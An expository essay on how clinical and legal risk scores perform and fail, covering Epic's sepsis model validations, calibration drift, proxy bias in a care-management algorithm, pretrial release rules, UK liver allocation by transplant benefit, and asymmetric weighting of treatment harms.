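Van Calster and Vickers built a model for men who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, but the operation doesn't help if the tissue is benign, so the model estimated the probability of benign tissue from five predictors. The researchers fitted it to 150 patients at a Norwegian hospital, where 52% had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where 27% did. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predicted probabilities were too extreme.

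A "positive" result here means the patient can avoid surgery. Leaving cancer in place is worse than an unneeded operation, so realistic thresholds are high. At thresholds between 65% and 90%, the model did worse than operating on everyone. After the researchers recalibrated it, it no longer did worse than either default, but they used the same Indiana patients, so this result is probably optimistic.

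They also cite other researchers' tests of established scores. The Framingham score, as modified by a British health agency, overestimated ten-year cardiovascular risk among British general practice patients. In that group, 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed the disease. The score was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and above, where 20% means that a missed case counts as four times as bad as a false positive. Two prostate cancer models were harmful in a group where 40.7% of patients had cancer. One was harmful at some thresholds below that rate because it underestimated risk, and the other was harmful at some thresholds above it because it overestimated risk.

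### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, developed a sepsis score from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the score.

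Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic's own documents and related reports had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

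The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the score raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations. The score caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity (the share of cases it caught) was 33%. The other 6,128 alerts were false alarms.

These counts show when the alerts were worth having. Sepsis occurred in 12.1% of the hospitalizations with an alert and 5.4% of those without one. The score therefore beat both defaults only at risk thresholds between 5.4% and 12.1%, which correspond to cost ratios from about 17 to 1 down to about 7 to 1. In the table, a false alarm has a loss of 1:

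| Loss from a missed case | No alerts | Alerts at a score of 6 | Alerts for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,208 | 12,964 | 35,903 |
| 9 | 22,968 | 21,509 | 35,903 |
| 15.7 | 39,981 | 32,902 | 35,903 |
| 19 | 48,488 | 38,599 | 35,903 |

The hospital's threshold implies a ratio of 15.7 to 1 if a score of 6 means a 6% risk. At that ratio, the score reduced the loss by 18% compared with no alerts and by 8% compared with alerts for everyone. At 9 to 1, it reduced the loss by only 6% compared with no alerts.

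Even these figures overstate the score's usefulness, because they count every case it flagged, including patients whom doctors were already treating. Wong and colleagues found that the score identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. If only those alerts were useful, the hospital had about 37 useless alerts for each useful one. That may be acceptable if staff can dismiss an alert in seconds, but too many alerts can lead them to ignore the useful ones. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Elsewhere, the score's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in the validations that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites.

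### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. The first version was a regression with fixed coefficients for every hospital, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, while the second combines many decision trees and learns from each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of cases. The last two columns of the table follow from their results:

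| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold | Sepsis rate among flagged patients | Share of patients flagged | Loss avoided at 9 to 1, compared with no alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 19% | 15% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 15% | 41% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 8% | 40% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 5% | 33% |

The AUC ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth. The new version did better than the old one at every site and threshold. When the old version caught 60% of cases, sepsis occurred in 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged. At the low end of that range, if a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alert, the old version's loss is higher than with no alerts.

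The scores were not interchangeable between hospitals, even after local training. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would miss more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have more false alarms with Michigan's. The highest AUC also did not come with the largest reduction in loss. MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon, but a larger share of its alerts were false alarms because sepsis was so rare there.

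The 60% sensitivity leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis during the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if a blood count isn't available yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the score caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. The alert burden was also higher than the table suggests, because the score updates every 15 minutes. Across the four systems, staff would have to review 21 to 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate.

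### Drift over time

A score can also become outdated in the hospitals where researchers built it. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used several methods to build models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function beginning in hospital. They built the models from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), the AUCs stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

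The effect on decisions depends on the threshold. Suppose a hospital treats patients with forecasts above 10% and only the base rate has changed. Elkan's correction would then turn a 10% forecast into a risk of 8.1%. The hospital would wrongly treat patients with forecasts between 10% and 12.3%, with a regret of at most 0.19 each at 9-to-1 costs. These figures are only a rough guide, because the patient population also became older and more patients had diabetes or a history of cancer.

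Van Calster and colleagues also describe a much larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts in-hospital deaths after heart surgery. Among 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUC showed no steady decline. Surgeons may have been operating on sicker patients because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved.

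EuroSCORE shows how little the theoretical bounds can guarantee in practice. In 2011, its forecasts were on average 4.8 percentage points too high, so the individual errors averaged at least 4.8 points in size. If a hospital used the score to select patients for an extra precaution, with losses weighted 9 to 1, the threshold bound on regret would be at least 0.48 per patient. Giving no one the precaution would have a total loss of only 0.25 per patient. The bound therefore can't establish that using the score is better than ignoring it, although it may well be.

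Calibration can drift without affecting decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) studied models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. Calibration shifted for some uses of the sepsis and delirium models, but their net benefit did not change. This is expected under the threshold rule if the errors seldom move forecasts across the threshold.

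### Updating a score

A hospital with one fixed threshold can update a risk score fairly simply. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that if true risk rises with the score, a score has the highest net benefit among all its recalibrated versions exactly when it is calibrated at the threshold. A hospital that intervenes above 10% therefore only needs patients with a score of 10% to have a 10% risk. It can leave errors at 3% or 40% uncorrected as long as true risk still rises with the score. If clinicians or patients use different thresholds, the score has to be calibrated at each of them.

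Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking. If patients with a score of 8% have a higher true risk than patients with a score of 12%, any score threshold that selects the first group for treatment also selects the second.

Hospitals also have to decide when to update. Davis and colleagues recommend responding to periods of rapid drift instead of relying only on annual or biannual updates. They add that the schedule should depend on the modelling method, because models built with some methods drift faster than others.

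### Whether simple scores survive change better

Hand argues that advanced methods have less of an advantage in practice than in published comparisons. The first few predictors and the simplest models capture most of what can be predicted, and each refinement adds less. Researchers measure these small gains on data from the training population, but people often use the scores in populations that differ from it.

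To show how small the gains from complex methods are, he compared linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest methods, with the best published result on each of ten randomly selected data sets. The linear method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over assigning every case to the most common class. In one data set, the error rates were 35% for that default, 22.1% for the linear method and 19.8% for the best method. If a change of population raised the best method's error rate by 3 points more than the linear method's, the linear method would become the more accurate of the two. In another data set, though, the linear method's error rate was 8.3%, nearly six times the best method's 1.4%. The comparison also involved no change of population, so it doesn't show that complex methods lose more accuracy when populations change.

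In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) analysed about 165,000 cases in which judges decided whether to release defendants without bail. Under their rule, defendants get points for age and for past failures to appear in court, and anyone with fewer than 10.5 points is released. A 35-year-old who has missed court twice has 2 + 8 = 10 points and is released, while a 22-year-old who has missed court once has 6 + 6 = 12 and must pay bail. For any given release rate, rules based on these points performed almost as well as a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with 64 predictors.

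Jung and colleagues estimate that the simple rule would raise the share of defendants released without bail from 69% to 84%, and the share failing to appear from 13.3% to 13.6%. That is about 150 fewer bail requirements and 3 more failures to appear per 1,000 cases. The rule is therefore better than the judges' decisions unless a failure to appear is more than 50 times as bad as requiring bail. But they built and tested their rules on random subsets of the same cases from 2010 to 2015, so they did not test whether the simple rule would last longer.

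A theorem by Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, gives a condition under which simplicity helps. They assume that risk is the sum of a linear part, which is the same in the old and new environments, and a nonlinear part, which may change. A flexible model learns both parts as they were in the old environment. A linear model learns only the first. Write g_s for the old nonlinear part and g_t for the new one. The flexible model's mean squared error minus the linear model's is then

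E[g_s²] − 2E[g_s g_t]

The linear model does better if E[g_s g_t]/E[g_s²] is below one half. Suppose that in the old hospital, an interaction between two test results raises risk by 2 points for half the patients and lowers it by 2 points for the rest. If the pattern is 40% as strong in a new hospital, the flexible model is off by 1.2 points and the linear model by 0.8. If it is 60% as strong, the errors are reversed. When the flexible model also has more sampling error, the pattern has to carry over more strongly for the flexible model to do better.

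Lin and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result. It assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, so it doesn't cover covariate shift. A linear model has no advantage if the change is in the linear part, and it does worse if the nonlinear part is stable. The theorem is also about squared error, so it doesn't cover decisions where one kind of mistake is worse than another. A flexible model could have higher squared error and still put more patients on the correct side of a 10% threshold.

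The evidence on actual drift is mixed. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed almost perfectly calibrated in later years, while the predictions of tree-based methods became slightly too extreme. But it cites another study, of dialysis patients, in which logistic regression was badly miscalibrated. In national data from the Veterans Affairs hospitals, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* found that random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions for both kidney injury and deaths within 30 days of admission.

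Epic's more complex second version also beat its simpler first version, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of complexity because the second version also learned from local records and addressed other faults in the first. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, suggests that using few predictors and recalibrating locally matter more than the type of model. One of its examples is a random forest, a nonlinear model, with only 20 predictors. It performed moderately well in five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it to local data. Using fewer predictors leaves fewer measurements whose meaning can change between hospitals, but the evidence doesn't support choosing a linear model just because the population may change.

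### When using a score spoils its evaluation

Effective treatment can mislead an analyst who evaluates a score, just as it can mislead one who refits it. Suppose a stroke score flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, the flagged patients have an average stroke risk of 25% and the other 800 have a risk of 5%, so 50 strokes would occur in the flagged group. The clinic treats that group and prevents 40 of them. Records now show a stroke rate of 5% in both groups, so the score appears useless. At a threshold of 10%, an analyst who counts only the strokes that occurred calculates a net benefit of −0.011, but the true figure is 0.033. Van Calster and colleagues describe this as a particular problem for scores that prompt effective treatment, because no one observes what would have happened without it.

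Courts have a similar gap in their records. When a judge sets bail, no one learns whether the defendant would have appeared in court if released without it. Jung and colleagues estimated these missing outcomes with a statistical model, which assumes that the records include all the relevant information judges had. They tested how much their conclusions depended on this assumption and found them robust. They also assumed that adopting their rule wouldn't change who came before the courts.

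The sepsis scores can have the opposite bias and look better than they are. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the score did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatments or tests. The second version did much better on a similar test by Wong and colleagues. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

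But alerts can also affect which patients count as having sepsis. The definition in the 2026 study requires both a culture of a body fluid and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient with failing organs, the patient may meet the definition, and the alert would then count as correct even if she had no infection. If a patient's sepsis triggers no alert, doctors miss it too, and she never gets antibiotics, the study doesn't count her as a missed case. Both effects make the score look more accurate.

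They may also favour the second version over the first. During the study, the first version ran silently and only the second version's alerts reached staff, so any extra cultures and antibiotics followed the second version's alerts. Wong and colleagues offer two reasons to think the bias was small: sepsis rates didn't change after hospitals installed the new version, and it replaced an existing alert without other changes to how staff worked. But a stable rate doesn't rule out a change in which patients received the diagnosis. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

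## Risk scores with wrong or disputed weights

A hospital whose risk score stays perfectly calibrated can still select the wrong patients if the score predicts the wrong outcome or its designers misjudged what matters. These faults are harder to find than drift because the usual tests compare forecasts with the outcome the designers chose.

### Spending as a measure of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so a widely used commercial algorithm scores patients to help choose who gets them. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that patients in the 97th percentile or above qualify automatically, while doctors advise on those from the 55th to the 96th. The algorithm's designers aimed to find the patients with the highest future health-care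 costs, which they used as a measure of need.

In a 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score. Among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average. The two groups went on to have similar costs at any given score, so the error was not in the cost forecast. But Black patients tend to receive less treatment than equally sick white patients, so their care costs less.

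Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a patient with good access to care and $1,600 for one with poor access. A programme that admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000 takes the first patient at four illnesses and the second at five. A lower cutoff would admit both sooner, but the second would still have to be 25% sicker than the first. Changing the cost ratio only moves the cutoff, so it can't fix this.

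Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically for enrolment, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias. They took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on national data from more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic conditions, and this version reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

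Using costs to measure who was sickest was mainly a factual error, because the measure could be checked against the records and shown to be wrong. Predicting costs would be reasonable if the only aim were to find expensive patients. The revised score still doesn't measure how much each patient would benefit from the programme, and some very sick people may benefit little.

Finding the error required a second measure of need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a small sample can be enough once such a measure exists. Its test compared three outcomes to predict (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

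The case can't show how common such errors are. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues limited their own conclusions to one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the bias was peculiar to that centre, and the researchers said that other algorithms for the same purpose typically predict costs too. But studies that find a large bias are more likely to be published than studies that find none, and errors in scores that outsiders can't examine may never be discovered, so published failures could overstate or understate the true rate.

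### When more information makes a proxy worse

Designers who can observe only a proxy may do better with fewer predictors. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a formula for when this happens. Let Y be the true outcome, and let d be the amount by which an extra predictor changes the forecast of the proxy. If both forecasts of the proxy are exact averages given their predictors, adding the extra one changes the mean squared error for the true outcome by

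E[d²] − 2E[dY]

The extra predictor helps only if the true outcome changes, on average, by more than half as much as the forecast does. Lin and colleagues give a condition of the same form for when a linear model still works after the population changes.

Suppose a court wants to predict crime but has records only of arrests. Half its defendants live in heavily policed districts, and adding the district to the score raises their predicted risk of arrest by 5 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 5. If their true risk of committing a crime is 2 points above the average for people with the same record, and everyone else's is 2 points below, including the district adds an error of 3 points for each defendant, while leaving it out adds only 2. If the true differences are 4 points, including the district adds an error of 1 point and leaving it out adds 4, so the court should include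 it.

The true difference could even be the reverse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a district where the police catch offenders more often. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Living in that district then raises the forecast of arrest, even though it indicates a lower risk of crime.

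Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They used real data on later arrests but simulated later crimes, because nobody records every crime. Leaving out location gave better predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. Including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The arrest data aren't enough to determine which assumption is true.

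Health records allow a more direct test, because they include illness as well as spending. Using data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 predictors, and the other used the 128 that remained after past spending and demographic variables were removed. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients. The data were synthetic, to protect patients' privacy, but approximated the statistical patterns of the original records.

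### Cost ratios in pretrial release

Even with a perfect forecast of crime or missed hearings, a judge deciding whom to release has to weigh those harms against the harm of needless detention. Suppose a defendant has a 15% risk of missing a hearing. If a missed hearing is four times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold for detention is 20% and the defendant goes free. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the defendant stays in jail. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 2% and few defendants would go free.

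A prosecutor and a defence lawyer can therefore agree on every forecast and disagree about most of the recommendations. Part of their disagreement may be about facts, such as how often people lose their jobs because they are detained, or how often someone who misses a hearing has fled rather than forgotten the date. Studies could narrow those differences, but they can't determine how many lost jobs are as bad as one failed prosecution.

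The weights also matter when a court combines several risks into one score. Suppose one defendant has a 20% risk of missing court and a 1% risk of committing a violent crime, and another has risks of 8% and 4%. The second is the worse risk if a violent crime is more than four times as bad as a missed hearing, and the first is if it is less. A judge who sees only the combined score can't tell which weight decided the ranking.

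Comparing a proposed rule with judges' existing decisions raises a further problem, because courts don't observe what detained defendants would have done. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, show how to limit the resulting uncertainty. Their main observation is that people whom both policies would detain make no difference to the comparison. The following example has 1,000 defendants:

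| Decision | Defendants | Would miss court if free |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and the rule both release | 650 | 75 |
| Only the judges release | 50 | 15 |
| Only the rule releases | 100 | Unknown |
| Judges and the rule both detain | 200 | Unknown |

Let x be the number of the 100 who would miss court, and let a missed hearing be five times as bad as a needless detention. The rule prevents 15 missed hearings, which reduces the loss by 75, and needlessly detains 35 people, which adds 35. Among the 100, it adds 5x for missed hearings and saves 100 − x in needless detentions. The rule's loss minus the judges' loss is

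6x − 140

which could be anything from −140 to 460. An analyst who put separate limits on each policy's loss and then subtracted them would get a range from −340 to 660, because she would count the uncertainty about the last 200 defendants twice.

The court can guarantee that the rule does no worse than the judges only by assuming a limit on x. If at most 20 of the 100 would miss court, the rule's loss is at least 20 lower than the judges'. This limit allows for a higher failure rate than the 13% among the people the judges released, which is sensible because judges may have detained people for good reasons that aren't in the records. The guarantee also depends on the weights. If a missed hearing is 50 times as bad as a needless detention, the rule's loss could be 205 higher than the judges' under the same limit.

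A randomised trial can avoid much of this uncertainty. Guerdan and colleagues describe a framework, proposed by Eli Ben-Michael and others in 2024, that randomly assigns whether a decision-maker receives an algorithm's recommendation. Suppose that in such a trial, judges who saw the score released 50 more defendants per 1,000, with 5 more missed hearings. Then 45 more defendants per 1,000 were released and came back to court. Because of random assignment, both groups have the same number of defendants who would come back if released, on average, so 45 fewer of them were detained needlessly. This assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

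Showing judges the score therefore did good overall if a missed hearing is less than nine times as bad as a needless detention, and harm if it is more. The trial supplies both counts, but people still have to decide how bad a missed hearing is relative to a needless detention. The trial also can't definitively show how well a court would do if it followed the algorithm without a judge, because some of the people the algorithm would release were in jail in both groups.

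### Three objectives for allocating livers

The British system for allocating donated livers has an explicit objective, which patients and doctors have disputed for years. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the system in March 2018. It covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total. Local transplant centres still decide who gets a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped.

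The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Allocation by need gives a liver to the patient most likely to die without it. Allocation by utility gives it to the patient likely to live longest afterwards. Allocation by benefit gives it to the patient whose survival would increase the most. With the following invented predictions of survival over five years, each goal selects a different patient:

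| Patient | Days without a transplant | Days with a transplant | Gain | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 | Need |
| B | 900 | 1,700 | 800 | Utility |
| C | 400 | 1,500 | 1,100 | Benefit |

The health service chose to allocate livers by benefit. For each liver, a computer uses information about the donor and the patient to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score for patients on the national list, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how the score combines a model of survival on the waiting list with one of survival after a transplant. They simulated the alternatives on patients whose records they had not used to build the models. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, the simulations showed that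 allocation by benefit would reduce deaths on the waiting list and maximise life-years across the population.

The early results agreed with the simulations. In the scheme's first two years, fewer patients died waiting, and survival after transplantation did not get worse. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic and the supply of livers also affected these figures, so they can't isolate the effect of the objective.

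### The five-year horizon and younger patients

The score counts survival only up to five years, so its designers in effect gave every later year of life a weight of zero. Suppose a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one, and a 35-year-old would live for 3 years without and 30 with. The younger patient would gain more over a lifetime (27 years against 11), but the older patient would gain more within the first five years (4 years against 2), so the older patient gets the liver.

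Predictions for patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit show how this works in practice. They use the unit's records from 2002 to 2023, together with some synthetic data:

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, a British index) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days of survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days of survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
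| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival after a transplant is close to the five-year maximum (1,826 days) for both younger and older patients, so the score can't reflect any further advantage that younger patients have. Nearly all of the difference in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before their disease was severe enough to meet the usual minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become extremely ill first.

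Whether the horizon is a mistake depends on what the scheme is for. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two expected results, more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Ignoring years after the fifth works against gaining more life-years, especially for younger patients. It may help reduce deaths on the list, because it favours patients who are likely to die soon. After the change, livers went to older patients who would previously have missed out, and death rates became similar across age groups. Someone who wanted equal chances of survival on the list could count that as a success.

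The forecast may also be wrong. Younger patients may look safer without a transplant than they are, because the waiting-list data have limited follow-up and may be biased. For example, if doctors used to give livers quickly to younger patients who were deteriorating, the records would contain few deaths among them. Correcting such an error would raise younger patients' scores without changing the objective.

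### Cancer, quality of life and the 2025 review

Patients with liver cancer may be in more danger from the tumour than from a failing liver. If designers predict survival with separate models for patients with and without cancer, an error in one model moves a whole group up or down the list. For example, if the cancer model overstates survival without a transplant by 200 days, every cancer patient's score is 200 days too low. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a single model for both groups, so that everyone's benefit is measured on the same scale. It acknowledges that there is still no consensus on whether benefit should affect allocation at all.

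For a smaller group of patients with other conditions, priority in the British scheme depends on waiting time rather than predicted survival. These patients have a separate list, which receives about one in ten livers at the main stage of offering, chosen by random draw. Fixing a group's share avoids having to decide how its members' needs compare with everyone else's, but someone still has to choose the share.

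The score omits quality of life. The charity PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties. *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft of an official review, reports that patients describe their time on the list as "years lost". It agrees with the review that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting. This is Neth's point about omitted attributes, which designers sometimes leave out because they can't measure them.

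Officials have so far mostly adjusted the forecast. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the survival models in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion with its advisers, it set the coefficient for being a hospital inpatient to zero, although that factor was statistically significant in the models for patients without cancer. Both changes altered predictor weights, and the scheme still measured benefit over five years.

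The 2025 review went further. According to PSC Support, the draft recommended a needs-based score that could include quality of life, a single system for cancer and the other conditions, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. In the invented example above, allocating by need rather than benefit would give the liver to patient A instead of patient C. Better survival data alone could not have justified this change, because it changes the objective.

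The recommendation about age could be either kind of change. If age lowers predicted survival only because of faults in the waiting-list data, removing it improves the forecast. If older patients do die sooner than equally sick younger patients, removing it makes the forecast worse and shifts livers towards younger patients. People may prefer that result, but then they are using a predictor weight to express a judgment about who should live. Putting that judgment in the objective would be clearer, because patients could see it and dispute it there. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient representatives complain that even the weights on the existing variables are unclear, and ask for peer review of the algorithm.

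Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would come next. Implementation may be slow, since PSC Support notes that some changes agreed earlier had still not happened after more than five years.

### Harm that counts extra

The disputes about livers and bail involve quantities that someone could in principle estimate, but some loss functions depend on quantities that no experiment can reveal. For example, many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient who would have survived without treatment than to fail to save a patient who would have died. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, show the effects of building that principle into the weights.

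They divide patients into four groups by what would happen with and without treatment:

| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive if treated | Treatment is harmless | Treatment saves the patient |
| Would die if treated | Treatment kills the patient | Treatment is useless |

Let g be the value of saving a patient, h the harm of killing one, and c the cost of the treatment. The expected gain from treating is

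g × (share saved) − h × (share killed) − c

A trial shows how many patients survive with treatment and how many survive without it. The difference between those survival rates, τ, equals the share saved minus the share killed. Substituting gives

expected gain = gτ − (h − g) × (share killed) − c

If h equals g, the middle term disappears, and the decision-maker needs only the trial's results. If h is larger, she also needs to know the share of patients the treatment kills. No trial can measure that share, because we can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. The 9-to-1 example avoids this problem by assuming that the intervention never causes a stroke.

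Suppose 80% of patients survive without a drug and 85% survive with it, and the drug costs nothing. The drug might save 5% of patients and kill none, or it might save 20% and kill 15%. Both produce the same survival rates, so a larger trial wouldn't help distinguish them. With weights of g = 1 for each patient saved and h = 2 for each patient killed, the expected gain from treating is 0.05 in the first case and −0.10 in the second. The clinic can know its weights and both survival rates exactly and still be unable to tell whether to use the drug.

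Ben-Michael and colleagues reply with minimax rules, which limit the worst loss compared with some other policy. The recommendation depends on which policy is used for comparison. Compared with never treating, the clinic could lose 0.10 by using the drug, so the rule is to withhold it. Compared with always treating, the clinic could lose 0.05 by withholding the drug, so the rule is to use it. Minimax regret compares each choice with the best policy for the true shares. The largest possible loss is then 0.10 from using the drug and 0.05 from withholding it, so the rule is to withhold it.

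Let the weight on harm be how many times worse it is to kill a patient than to fail to save one. With these survival rates, the drug is the better choice whatever share of patients it kills, as long as this weight is at most 1.33. Between 1.33 and 1.67, the better choice depends on that unknown share, and minimax regret favours the drug. Above 1.67, minimax regret favours withholding the drug.

A strong objection to giving harm extra weight is that withholding the drug leads to 50 more deaths per 1,000 patients, whichever possibility is true. A doctor who withholds it accepts those deaths to avoid the risk of causing others. Defenders of "do no harm" may find this acceptable, and data can't prove them wrong, but designers should at least know how many more patients die.

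Learning more about each patient can narrow the uncertainty about the share killed by the drug, even though studying more patients can't. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In the first, everyone survives without the drug and 70% survive with it. In the second, 60% survive without it and everyone survives with it. Overall survival is still 80% without the drug and 85% with it, but the clinic now knows that the drug kills 30% of the first group and nobody in the second. It should treat only the second group, which raises overall survival to 100%. Real tests rarely separate patients so cleanly, so some uncertainty about the share killed usually remains.

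Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive procedure for diagnosing heart and lung problems. They varied how much more weight they gave to causing a death than to failing to prevent one, and compared the resulting policies with always using the procedure, never using it, and using it optimally. The recommended policies differed substantially depending on both the weight and the comparison policy. Policies with a lower limit on how many patients the procedure might kill had a higher limit on how many patients doctors might fail to save.
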